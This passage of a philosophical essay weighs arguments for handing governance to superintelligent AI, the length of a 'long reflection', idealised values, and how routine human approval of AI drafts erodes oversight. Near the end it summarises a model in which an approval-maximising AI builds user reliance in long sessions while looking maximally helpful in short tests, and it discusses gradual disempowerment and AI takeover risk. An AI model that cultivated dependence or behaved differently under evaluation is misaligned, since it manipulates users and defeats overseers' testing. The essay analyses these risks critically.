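Without the conditions, the essay's guesses about value could justify a reckless handoff. If an optimal world is worth 100, an unguided one 1, and a failed handoff 0, handing off beats never handing off as long as it has more than a 1% chance of success. If failure is as bad as success is good, at −100, the chance has to be above 50.5%. Whether to hand off therefore depends heavily on how bad a failure would be, and a misaligned AI with permanent control could be very bad.

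The same numbers also support waiting. If waiting raised the chance of success from 50% to 60%, and failure were worth 0, it would be worthwhile even if it reduced the future's value by up to a sixth. Bentham's Bulldog says his essay is mainly about whether to hand off, not when, but timing may be the more important question for anyone alive during the transition.

He denies that keeping power in human hands is obviously the safer starting point. People have locked in harmful institutions for centuries, and power could also pass from AI back to humans. He would like an early handoff to be reversible through something like a constitutional convention. But while people can hand power to a more capable system whenever they like, they can get it back only if that system cooperates. A legal right to reclaim power would therefore help little if the alignment condition has failed, which is when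 people would most need it.

He makes two proposals to stop a company or government from building the ruling AI to serve its own interests. An international project could build it, or governments could require models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan before anyone carried it out. Requiring agreement would make it harder for one developer to impose its values, though it would help less if someone could alter several of the models at once. The danger also continues after the handoff, because anyone who could secretly retrain the AI would gain control of every institution it ran.

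### Virtue, speed and unwelcome advice

Bentham's Bulldog says that AIs are already "nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people". He sees no clear limit to how compassionate or honourable an AI could become, because developers can aim at moral goodness and evolution did not. But developers also aim to please customers, and the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that what pleases users can also mislead them. Being agreeable to a user is also weak evidence of how a system would behave with an army at its disposal. The alignment condition partly addresses this, since it covers how models behave when they have a chance to misbehave.

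A superintelligence would by definition be more intelligent than people, so that premise is hard to dispute. Some threats may also move too fast for any person to respond, but people can deal with those by delegating specific emergency powers in advance, as airlines do with collision avoidance. The need to respond to some threats within seconds does not justify giving AI a decision about distant galaxies that could wait for decades.

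Some evidence supports the third premise. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it, and few who think they should give most of their money away do so. Bentham's Bulldog adds that the remaining errors are likely to be the ones people least want to correct, since they have already fixed the easier ones. Still, people have sometimes acted on moral arguments that were unwelcome at first, including arguments against slavery. In the puzzle and persuasion experiments, people were also quite willing to adopt a chatbot's answer or move towards its opinion. Nobody in those experiments had to make a large sacrifice for wild animals, so the results do not refute him, but they make it less certain that people would ignore a superintelligence.

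The premise that people would refuse to follow unwelcome moral advice is also a problem for his own plan, because it gives them an obvious reason not to hand power to an adviser that will act on such advice anyway. He replies that people already let future generations take over despite expecting to disagree with them, and that a chief executive may hand over to a more able successor with somewhat different values. But parents usually expect to influence the next generation, and a board can dismiss the successor.

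A deal between factions might avoid the problem, but only by exploiting their overconfidence. Suppose three movements with incompatible views are each 60% sure that a wise AI would side with them. The probabilities add up to 180%, so at least some of the movements are badly mistaken, and at least two will be disappointed. The losers would then want to reverse the handoff if the deal allowed it. Removing that option would make the deal more stable, but it would also remove the protection against having chosen the wrong AI.

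### An amateur's veto

Bentham's Bulldog argues against leaving people in charge with AI as their adviser. In his view, once AI is the better decision-maker, a human veto would make its decisions worse, just as Magnus Carlsen, the strongest chess player of his generation, would play worse if a complete amateur could veto his moves.

A person working with a chess engine could once beat a stronger engine playing alone, and this has been used as a model for a temporary period in which humans and AI make decisions jointly. Danaher used the same example in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), when such teams were still thought to play the best chess. Even then, the best human players did not make the best partners, because they second-guessed the computer too often. Danaher drew the gloomier lesson that if partnership works best when people defer, it could turn them into recipients of a machine's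 wisdom who no longer shape their own lives.

In chess, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and the rules determine whether someone has won. Some political decisions are similar. If a government only wants to stop an epidemic with the fewest deaths, an expert's plan can be better in much the same way as Carlsen's move. But suppose a woman hires Carlsen to play her nephew and wants the boy to enjoy the game. If she vetoed a crushing attack, Carlsen would be less likely to win, but he would learn what she wanted from the game. Vetoing a decision about values can also show an adviser what a person wants, provided she understands what she is refusing.

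If objective moral facts exist, some moral decisions may be objectively correct, but an AI that made them would still be unable to show anyone that they were. If no such facts exist, the goal is a compromise among human values, and people's objections are part of the evidence about what that compromise should contain.

Vetoes also protect people from one another. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley defends a pluralist democracy in which people with very different ideas of the good life have veto points, so that no group can impose its vision on everyone else. A religious minority that blocks a law against its schools may know less about education than the ministry, but its veto serves its purpose if the minority can go on living as it thinks right, whether or not the schools improve.

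A poor judge's veto can be useful even where there is a right answer, if mistakes are costly enough. Suppose 99% of an AI's proposals are good and gain 1 unit each, while 1% are bad and lose $L$. A reviewer wrongly blocks a tenth of the good ones and catches half of the bad ones. The average results are

$$0.99 - 0.01L \quad\text{without the veto,}\qquad 0.891 - 0.005L \quad\text{with it}$$

The veto helps if $L$ is more than about 20. In chess, a blunder loses one game, so Carlsen should ignore the amateur. A decision that could permanently ruin civilisation is a better candidate for a veto. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that blocking a good proposal might also lose galaxies, or that a superintelligence's errors would be too subtle for the reviewer to catch. The second reply is stronger, because a blocked proposal can often be proposed again later, but a reviewer who catches no errors only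 does harm.

### Examining a better philosopher

The case depends on knowing that an AI is good at moral philosophy. In his follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if it could not, he thinks AI would probably get closer than people do. Humans know things they cannot directly verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution gave them that ability without selecting for philosophy, so he expects deliberately trained AI to do at least as well.

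He rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates. He considers the possibility that superintelligence will bring philosophical skill with it, as well as two ways to produce and test that skill deliberately.

The first is an "escalating ladder". People can often recognise better philosophy than they could write, so human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning and help train some that surpass human philosophers. Those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. He admits that this process might never converge, because an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian could reason equally well and still disagree. Fin Moorhouse, the interviewer on a podcast for Forethought, doubted that AI systems could evaluate themselves and their successors as well as the plan requires.

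The ladder also has trouble with strange conclusions. According to the podcast's notes, selecting against answers that seem weird to people could lock in something mediocre. If graders reject a surprising moral view, they may discard the kind of discovery the system was built to make. If they accept it because the argument looks good, they have no independent way to tell whether the argument is persuasive but wrong. Checking for hidden premises and contradictions would catch some bad philosophy, but two opposed theories can both pass.

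The second method comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, for example, while another might prefer simple general theories. The developers would test which did best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask those systems about ethics. This is a clever way around the lack of known correct answers in ethics, and it could expose a method that is bad at reasoning in general.

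Testing AIs on forecasts and proofs could not separate two systems that differ only in their moral starting points. Suppose one AI has the totalist's intuitions and another has the critical-level theorist's, but they share every method for learning facts. They should make the same weather forecasts and prove the same theorems, and so get identical scores, yet they would recommend filling the universe with very different populations. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics may depend on having the right initial intuitions, but he hopes that superintelligence would at least lack common human biases, such as a failure to grasp large numbers. That would help with some errors, but the theories partly disagree about whether a trillion times as many lives matter a trillion times as much, so someone would first have to decide whether the human reaction is a bias.

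He would combine several methods and trust the answers they agree on. But as with any group of advisers, their agreement could come from an assumption they all learned from human writing.

None of this means people should build AI with one fixed moral theory. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* explains that a moral reasoner must be able to step back from its own aims and ask whether pursuing them is right, and that this ability does not guarantee a correct answer. That supports making AI reflective, but it gives people no way to confirm that the AI's reflection has led it to the right answer.

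### Who would lose the vote

Bentham's Bulldog takes seriously the worry that a handoff would disenfranchise humans. His first answer is that citizens already hand power to elected representatives. The podcast considered an elected "President Claude", and the comparison works for such an AI if it has a limited term and faces real rivals, but not for a handoff that people cannot undo. Voters can remove a government they dislike without understanding every law, which gives the government a reason to listen to them.

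He also points out that few people object to denying children the vote. Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, calls the difference between children and adults a "competence gap". Interfering in someone's choices is generally wrong even if it prevents mistakes, but the gap can justify it for children when the mistakes would be serious enough. Estlund asks whether a large enough gap among adults could justify epistocracy, or rule by those who know better. Superintelligence would widen the gap far beyond anything a human elite could claim, which strengthens the argument. But good parents prepare children to run their own lives, while the essay's handoff has no such purpose and would keep adults as wards indefinitely.

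A more original argument appeals to digital minds. Nearly all future beings may be digital, and Nick Bostrom once estimated that they could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one. Denying these minds any say would disenfranchise far more beings than handing decisions to AI would. Bentham's Bulldog argues that, even after allowing for uncertainty, billions of beings would benefit for each human who lost political power.

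If there were 10 billion humans and a trillion digital minds, and all deserved equal votes, humans would have about 1% of the vote. Consistent democrats would have to accept that. But this argument differs from the argument that the wisest should rule. Citizens get the vote because the laws affect them, however foolish they are, so a trillion confused digital minds would qualify, and a single brilliant AI would get only one vote. Someone who wants the best philosophers to rule has no reason to care how many minds there are of each kind. The essay uses both arguments, and they could lead to quite different governments.

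People can also still choose how many digital minds to create. *Our moral obligation toward future sentient AIs?* (Wood, 2024) questions whether our ability to imagine sentient AIs makes it wrong to prevent them from existing. A party that could copy a million supporters overnight could win elections that way, so a digital democracy would need rules about copying before it gave copies the vote. Guive Assadi, who argues for AI property rights, said in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that such rights do not really make sense for current models. Governments could protect digital minds from cruelty long before deciding whether to let them govern.

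As a compromise, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans keep full control of the solar system while AI decides how to use the rest of the universe. Most people care mainly about what happens near Earth, and he thinks they would have little objection to happy beings elsewhere. The Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion stars, so people could satisfy most of their ordinary wishes with a tiny share of what exists. He accepts that this arrangement would let humans continue making moral errors within the solar system.

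The compromise also depends on the AIs honoring it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that whoever first seized resources beyond Earth could gain roughly a billionfold increase in energy, enough to dominate everyone else without fighting. Humans who gave up everything outside the solar system would be the weaker party. Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* discusses how property rights could erode as people lose economic and political leverage. Under the compromise, people would hand over fewer decisions, but they would still have to trust AI with their safety.

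### Whether taking part matters in itself

Bentham's Bulldog's last answer is that democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. Richard Arneson defends that view in "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just" (2004), arguing that nobody has a right to a share of political power apart from the good it does. On this view, an AI that reliably produced more just outcomes than voters did should govern.

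Niko Kolodny disagrees. In "Rule Over None II" (2014), he argues that democracy is valuable because it supports social equality. An equal chance to influence political decisions helps ensure that no citizen is another's inferior, which people would still be under a kind and competent master. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that because people disagree about justice and tend to favour their own interests without noticing, a government's sincere claim to treat everyone equally is not enough. People can see that they are treated equally only if each has an equal say.

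Christiano's argument applies fairly directly to a handoff. An AI might weigh everybody's interests perfectly, but citizens who could not follow its reasoning would have to take that on trust. Kolodny's argument is harder to apply, because being subject to a machine may be more like being subject to the weather than to a master, unless some person controls the machine. But under the essay's proposal, digital minds would count as members of society with political rights. The more they resemble persons, the more their permanent rule over humans resembles the kind of hierarchy Kolodny objects to.

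Danaher calls government that relies on algorithms to structure decisions "algocracy". He intends the word to be neutral and does not mean a takeover by machines. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns goods to whatever shelf has room. Workers know this is meant to save space, but they cannot find anything unless the system directs them. If governments adopted similarly opaque systems for taxes or policing, citizens could be in the same position.

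Danaher thinks a government has rightful authority only if its results are good enough and its procedures let people take part and understand what is happening. If an algorithm is used to catch tax evaders, people have to be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, not just know that it works. Requiring human review would not necessarily solve this, since most citizens would depend on a small group of experts to explain the system. He does not recommend simply banning such algorithms either, because they may collect taxes more effectively and treat minorities more fairly than biased officials.

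*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity undermines authority only when it leads to further violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to owe such duties in the relevant sense. Objections to secretive human rulers may therefore not apply to algorithms. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) agrees that the most popular objections to rule by the wise do not apply to an AI ruler, but he offers a new one. He argues that a people needs the opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together, and that an AI that made the right decisions for them would take that opportunity away.

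Suppose one country abolishes an unjust practice after decades of argument, and another abolishes it within a day because its AI ruler orders it. The second country spares the victims decades of suffering, which surely matters more than the pride the first country's citizens take in having done it themselves. But if both countries could end the practice on the same day, Donahue's objection gives people a reason to prefer doing it themselves. The most plausible general view seems to be that participation has some value apart from its results, but that sufficiently terrible results can outweigh that value.

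Bentham's Bulldog relies on such an alternative when he compares human voting rights with the suffering of galaxies. The comparison favours a handoff only if nothing less drastic would prevent the suffering. People could instead give digital minds legal protection, or use AI to become better voters. *Building Political Superintelligence* cites research by Snyder and Strömberg in which heavier newspaper coverage led American voters to know more about their candidates and was associated with harder-working legislators. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that better information would be enough, because he thinks people lack moral motivation more than knowledge. If he is right, using AI to inform voters would help less, but people would also be less likely to build a morally scrupulous AI to rule them.

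### The charge that such futures are anti-human

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the pursuit of human-level AI itself. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), they trace it to a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They argue that these movements inherit ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that promises of a technological utopia help excuse the concentration of power and present harms to marginalised people. Torres has since used the term "pro-extinctionism" for the wish to see digital beings replace humanity.

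In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Shannon Vallor describes today's AI as a mirror that reflects the human past recorded in its training data. She warns that people who look to it for wisdom may repeat old patterns and forget their own ability to become something new. She has also objected that talk of "superhuman" AI reduces being human to performing tasks efficiently. *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges* (2026) similarly argues that AI and democratic decline both produce deference and stunt people's capacity to reason, question and act.

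These critics can object to specific claims in the handoff essay. In a footnote, Bentham's Bulldog borrows terms from the writer Daniel Faggella and says he prefers a "worthy successor" to an "eternal hominid kingdom". He compares human decision-makers to amateurs and children, and he regards the permanent loss of human control over most important matters as desirable if the right AI takes over. Vallor's concern for human agency applies fully to this position. Her description of AI as a mirror applies less well, because he is talking about future systems that would change their values for good reasons, and he might answer that the aim is to escape past errors.

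The charge that he wants human extinction does not fit his position, because he would leave humans the solar system and wants their interests to count. The charge of eugenics is also weak, because he gives moral weight to animals and digital minds for their capacity to suffer or flourish, not for their intelligence. But he would distribute power according to ability, and people with experience of rulers who claimed superior wisdom have reason to be suspicious of that.

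A criticism of the handoff essay does not automatically apply to everyone who plans for superintelligence. Forethought's proposed tools are meant to keep people in charge, and MacAskill's sketch of viatopia includes public deliberation. These proposals could still fail, for instance by encouraging people to approve whatever a briefing recommends. But they would then fail by their own standards, whereas the handoff essay treats the end of human control as part of success.

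Longtermists can reply that caring about digital minds doesn't devalue humans, just as caring about foreigners doesn't devalue one's neighbours. If a future contained a trillion beings in agony, it would be strange to call people pro-human for ignoring them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only humans matter, but it supports only moral concern for digital minds, which doesn't require making them rulers.

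They can also reject the idea that only near-perfect futures are worth having. A contribution to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that scoring futures as a fraction of the best possible one can make a wonderful world look almost worthless. A future without today's misery might score close to zero, even though its joy and freedom would be real. Someone who accepts this may still want to aim higher, but has less reason to risk a very good human future on an AI whose moral judgement nobody can verify. In the same spirit, Forethought suggests delaying widespread space settlement and restricting early grabs for resources. That would keep a later handoff possible without making the present generation decide on one.

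## Whether people can delegate changes in their values

Postponing irreversible choices gives people time to work out what they value, but estimates of how long that would take differ widely. When MacAskill introduced the long reflection in 2018, he imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview that year he suggested it might last a million. A Global Priorities Institute research agenda, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), put it at "perhaps tens of thousands of years". MacAskill has since dropped the assumption that reflection must be long, in his viatopia essay for Forethought, and Bentham's Bulldog writes in *For A Deep Reflection* that something like it "wouldn't take that long" once AI can automate intellectual work.

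In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) says his impression is that people in the field now take seriously the idea of a reflection lasting weeks or months. He thinks this idea confuses two different processes. Forethought published the essay in its *ForeWord* newsletter as one of its own articles, whereas the piece that argued for handing decisions to AI was a guest post.

### Learning and becoming

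Torges uses "learning" to mean forming more accurate beliefs about matters of fact, including mathematics, and "becoming" to mean changing what one values and how one makes decisions. He considers becoming the most valuable result of a long reflection. AI can speed up learning enormously because it can search for evidence and arguments in parallel, but Torges thinks becoming takes about a human lifetime, or perhaps several generations.

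Suppose a 10,000-year reflection would consist of 9,900 years of learning followed by 100 years of becoming. If AI made the learning a million times faster, the learning would take less than four days, but the becoming would still take a century. To finish the whole reflection in six months, people could spend at most 0.005% of the original 10,000 years on becoming.

People could accept an AI's findings at once, but understanding them would take much longer. Torges expects most people to accept them without waiting to understand, because the systems will keep turning out to be right and people who defer quickly will get ahead. Such quick deference seems likely where events soon show who was right, but less likely for a treaty or a theory of consciousness.

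In *The Gentle Romance*, a short story published by Asimov Press, a man finds an AI service that simulates his reasoning and tells him what he would think after longer reflection. For a software problem, this would save him time, since a good solution works no matter who thought of it. But if the service told him that he would eventually forgive his brother, he might still be angry.

### Which better self to ask

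Many people think that a person's real values are the ones she would hold if she knew more and thought better. An AI system that could work out what she would value then might give her the results of centuries of reflection immediately. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines a philosophical version of this idea, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would value it after some process of idealisation, such as learning all the relevant facts.

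This works well for simple mistakes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. But most people's desires and principles conflict, and nothing in their brains records which should win, so the process has to settle what their aims are as well as correct their factual mistakes.

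Carlsmith can't find a privileged way to idealise a person's values. Full information doesn't determine how she should weigh one desire against another, and the order in which she learns things may affect which values she ends up with. She could use whatever process she favours now, but she may be torn between several, or favour one that shuts out unwelcome facts. She could instead use the process she would favour once idealised, but that is circular, and far too many processes would pass the test, since even someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

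Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. This being can't explain the appeal to the present Carlsmith, but insists that filling the world with happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious or just acquired values that are alien to his.

Combining several better selves does not remove the problem, as Torges points out in a note, because somebody has to choose the rule for combining them. Suppose an AI system simulates a woman reflecting in three ways, and each simulated self scores two uses for her share of the future's resources:

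| Simulated self | Wilderness | City |
|---|---|---|
| Studies alone | 100 | 60 |
| Debates with others | 40 | 50 |
| Meditates | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 60 | 53 |

The average favours the wilderness, but a majority vote favours the city.

The simulations could still be useful. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his plausible better selves would want to eat bricks or torture cats, so their agreement can show that some plans would be mistakes for him. AI might rule out many futures this way in an afternoon, even if it could not pick one. Carlsmith treats idealised selves as advisers whose authority depends on his choosing to listen. He would readily defer to a version of himself that could see everywhere in space and time but was not much cleverer than he is, though his confidence fades as the adviser becomes stranger.

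### Hearing where one would end up

Torges has a further objection that would apply even if every process gave the same answer. Suppose an AI system tells the woman that if she reflected more, she would come to value producing as much of a particular crystalline structure as possible. She may believe this completely and still not care about the crystals. Torges concludes that only going through the reflection herself can change her values.

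The argument draws on two philosophers. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses choices such as whether to have a child. Someone who has never had a child can't know what it will be like for her, and the experience may change what she cares about. She therefore can't decide just by imagining the outcome and consulting her present preferences. Torges argues that simulations don't solve this problem. An AI system can give her facts about the parent she would become, but she would have to have changed already to know what that parent knows.

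Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about how people acquire new values on purpose. A student who takes a music class hoping to come to love classical music can't yet appreciate most of what is good about it. She has to start from an incomplete sense of its value and improve that sense by listening and practising.

Torges is right that a bare conclusion seldom changes what anyone cares about. But an AI system could also supply the reasons, which sometimes change people's values quickly. Carlsmith describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would lose interest if she learned that she mainly wanted to impress a friend. He also describes Cindy, who tries to raise average welfare but would switch to total welfare if she understood the odder implications of her view. Either might change within a day. AI could speed up changes like these, which closely follow learning something.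 Learning to love music or forgiving a brother would probably take longer.

The human timescale also applies only if the people reflecting are biological. A digital person who ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain could live through 80 years of experience in about a month. Torges regards a simulated copy as somebody else, so he sees asking it to decide as like asking a friend to make all one's decisions. That comparison does not apply to a digital citizen who reflects on her own behalf. In a society with many such citizens, some could finish reflecting before their human neighbours had properly begun.

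### Predicting a person's choice

Instead of describing a better self, an AI system might predict what a person will actually choose. Torges thinks this fails too, because she hears the prediction before she chooses. If $f(p)$ is what she does after hearing prediction $p$, the prediction comes true only if

$$f(p) = p$$

Suppose a system tells a person what she will choose. If she would defy every prediction, the system has nothing true to tell her about her choice. If exactly one prediction would come true after she heard it, either she would have made that choice anyway, so the prediction didn't help her, or hearing it caused her choice. More than one prediction might also come true if told. For example, a man might grow cynical if told he would grow cynical, and generous if told he would grow generous. The system would then decide his character by choosing which prediction to tell him.

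This is a good argument against unconditional predictions, but it doesn't apply to conditional ones. "If you take this job, you will grow cynical" can be true and still help someone who then turns the job down. Forecasts like this could save people years of learning from experience, while leaving them to decide what to care about.

### If there are moral facts

Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone values, so a superintelligence might discover them and tell people. Torges accepts that AI could then speed up moral learning considerably, but argues that people would still have to care about what they learned. They might find the truth alien or abhorrent and not want to overcome that reaction. He allows an exception if merely grasping a moral fact would overwhelmingly motivate anyone to act on it, though few philosophers think moral knowledge has this effect.

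A person can, however, want to do the right thing before knowing what it is. Suppose a slaveholder wants to act rightly and learns from a source he has good reason to trust that slavery is wrong. He may need years to see the people he enslaved as equals, but he can free them tomorrow. Enoch defends moral deference for the same reason, that other people should not have to suffer while someone's values change. This is a serious objection to letting injustice continue until people's values change, though it depends on having good grounds to trust the source.

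Torges and Bentham's Bulldog both think people might not act on moral truths an AI told them. Bentham's Bulldog takes this as a reason to let AI make the decisions, while Torges emphasises that people would still have to choose whether to follow the advice. Much of the disagreement depends on whether there is a moral truth. If there is, waiting for people to accept it could harm a great many others. Otherwise, an AI that acts before people have decided what they value has no correct answer to act on.

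### Choosing to be guided

Somebody might knowingly ask an AI system to act on the values she would eventually reach. Torges replies that she would still have to choose which system to ask. One system might produce the crystals she would come to value, another might follow the moral facts whether or not she liked them, and another might serve her present values. An AI system could describe what each would do, but she could not learn from this which was right.

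So she can't delegate everything, but choosing one adviser is much less work than making thousands of decisions, and she can do it with the values she already has. Similarly, a woman today might join a convent because she believes she will live better under an abbess's guidance than by her own judgement. Her obedience expresses one of her values, and the choice remains hers as long as she can leave if she stops holding that value. Nothing in Torges's argument shows that she is wrong to value being guided. But if she obeys for ten years without coming to share the abbess's values, she has delegated her decisions without changing her own values.

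A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested taking small steps, with the person at each step endorsing the next. People might start by asking what they would think if they no longer had to worry about extinction or destructive conflict, and let those slightly better-placed selves choose the next improvement. Carlsmith thought this was a reasonable way to defer. The commenter admitted that the process gets hard once the obvious problems are fixed, and that even the early steps involve value judgements, because they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

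Small steps can also lead a long way. If each step preserved 99% of what a person cared about, a hundred steps would preserve

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

A person can approve of each step in a change to her values without approving of the whole change, because she might reject the final result if she saw it at the start. That wouldn't prove the result is bad, since growing up can also give people values they would have rejected as children.

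### Mentors and their influence

Torges thinks AI can still help with becoming as a mentor, coach, friend or artist does, by encouraging, teaching and warning people while they change. But as with the guardian coach, a mentor who helps form someone's values also helps form the standard that person will use to judge the mentoring. So Torges says people can't judge such influence by its outcome and must look at the means and the quality of the relationship. Auditors might be able to check some of this in an AI system, but they would need their own view of what good influence is.

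Carlsmith considers a more specific test, which is whether the method would have worked for any message. If a fiery speaker could convince an audience of anything, the audience's agreement is no sign that he is worth following. But children also become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few people would call that brainwashing. Other influences are troubling because of their content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too has to decide whether to read it. Beforehand she might see it as a kind of poison, though after reading it she would think it had shown her a better way to live.

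Speed makes this harder. The persuasion experiments showed that AI can change people's stated beliefs within minutes. When a change in values takes years, a person has time to try living by the new values and talk to friends who knew her before. If an AI mentor could produce the same change in a week, she would have much less chance to notice a bad influence or change her mind, even if the mentor meant well.

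### Length is a choice

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests not fixing the length of reflection in advance. He warns that a government that can secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40, until nobody could remove it. Reflection could be extended in the same way. The country that leads in AI might pause development for a month, decide it needed another month, and then a few more. Or a global convention might spend a month writing a constitution for the world after superintelligence, and adopt a temporary one for a year while it kept working.

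If the first period lasted a month and each later one were twice as long as the last, 17 periods would cover more than 10,000 years. That would take 16 renewals. If each had an independent 90% chance of approval, the chance that all 16 were approved would be $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%. People might stop because they were tired of waiting or a rival was catching up, rather than because they had reflected enough. Still, a month is far easier to agree on than a century, and people would make each later decision with better advice.

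MacAskill says reflection might take thousands of years if people want to do all of it themselves and won't defer to AI advisers, or it might take only months. In his closing section, "Length is a choice", Torges replies that it could take months only if people handed almost all of their reflection to AI. He thinks they will have good reason to do that for learning once the systems have proved reliable. But if they also delegated becoming, the changes in their values, he says they would be letting the whole future be decided by the people they might have become after thousands of years of reflection that never happened. Torges does not claim this would always be wrong. He says it is not obviously right, because he would have to live in the resulting world with the values he has now.

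A slow reflection would not give today's people control over its conclusions either. After 10,000 years of actual thinking, their descendants could hold values just as alien to people today. The advantage of the slow version is that society and its members would change together, so fewer people would live in a world built for values they had never held.

But Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, questions whether humanity could sustain a slow reflection for 10,000 years without harming people or the environment. He also suggests that moral philosophy may need real situations to thrive. That fits Torges's view that values change through experience, and it counts against pausing ordinary life while everyone thinks.

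Owen Cotton-Barratt has proposed an alternative, which Arel calls "ongoing reflection" in *Viatopia and Buy-In* (2025). People would think carefully at each stage about the decisions they face, without expecting one process to settle everything. The length of reflection would then matter much less, except for irreversible choices such as how to divide up the galaxies.

Forecasts of people's future values could help with those choices before anyone holds the values. If an AI system predicted that most citizens would come to care about the crystals within a century, their government could protect the existing crystals without having to start producing more. It could also leave some resources unclaimed, so that citizens could make crystals later if they did come to care.

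## How approval becomes routine, and safeguards against it

A government that leaves resources in space unclaimed assumes its citizens will still be making the decisions when the question comes up again. But citizens could keep the right to decide and still end up approving whatever AI systems propose, through a series of choices that each seemed sensible at the time.

### From judging to signing

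Suppose an official in a finance ministry reviews an AI system's recommendations and objects when she disagrees. Pursuing an objection costs £1,000 in staff time and a correct one saves £10,000, so objecting is worthwhile as long as she has at least a one in ten chance of being right. At first she has no idea whether she or the system is more likely to be right. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from experience, then puts her chance of winning the next disagreement, after losing $n$ in a row, at

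$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

After losing nine disagreements with the system, her chance of winning the next is one in eleven, and she stops objecting. That is reasonable, but it also stops her from learning anything more. If the system gets worse a year later, or moves on to a subject it handles badly, her only evidence will be the nine disagreements she lost.

Objecting is also more work than agreeing. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, finds a precedent in Ming China. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to concentrate power in the throne, but no emperor could handle every report from the provinces himself, so secretaries attached a proposed reply to each one. Only the emperor could approve or replace the draft, but replacing it meant working through the question himself, so the draft usually became the decision. Niu thinks AI drafts have the same advantage, and that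 fear of blame adds to it. An official who wrongly overrules the system has to explain why she ignored it, but she can blame the system if she follows its advice and the advice is wrong.

An AI system that maximises its users' approval could have a reason to make them more reliant. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an adviser's messages a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. After each message, the fraction becomes

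$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is how strongly each message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. If each message removes 1% of her remaining independence and her reliance doesn't fade, she follows the adviser 63% of the time after 100 messages and 95% of the time after 300.

In Oberman's main example, an answer that builds reliance earns 0.1 units less approval than the most helpful answer would. But it adds about 0.01 to the approval of every later answer, because a reliant user questions less. The system discounts future approval by 5% per answer, so it needs 15 later answers to recover the loss. In sessions of 16 or more answers, the best strategy is therefore to build reliance first. In shorter sessions, it is always to be as helpful as possible, so developers who tested the system only in those would never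 see the problem.

Oberman calls the equation a caricature, and it does leave out something important. The person in the model either obeys a message or ignores it, but never uses it to form her own plan, as people do when they take advice in the full sense. The proof is about an idealised system that seeks approval, and it doesn't show that any existing product behaves this way.

### Competition, lost skill and clean records

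An organisation that sees the danger could insist on careful review, but some of its rivals may not. Suppose half the firms in an industry, measured by size, review their AI systems' decisions and grow by 3% a year, while the other half skip the review and grow by 10%. After 20 years the careful firms make up only 21% of the industry, although none of them has changed its policy.

Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, rather than with AI alone. If such teams do more work but express human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want even while people are still employed to do it.

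Skills may also decline before people start using AI. The studies of doctors measured the effect on people who already use it, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms and workers to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will take it over. A ministry that expects to have an excellent AI negotiator in five years has little reason to train junior diplomats now, so it will have fewer people able to judge the negotiator when it arrives.

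*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain in which human deliberation comes to look inefficient, institutions delegate more, and people lose the capacity to contest decisions, until the loss is irreversible. People still have their votes and formal authority at the end. Any link could break, for instance if voters decide that slow deliberation is worth the extra time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. A parliament's regular votes are therefore weak evidence that it is still in charge. It would be more informative to know whether it could change how the government uses its AI systems, and whether anybody has tried.

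The public record may not reveal the problem either because, as Niu points out, an administration that hides its problems can produce as clean a record as one that solves them. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority flagged possible fraud with an algorithm that treated dual nationality as one sign of risk. Officials had the authority to review individual files, but in practice families could not overcome the presumption of guilt that came with the flag.

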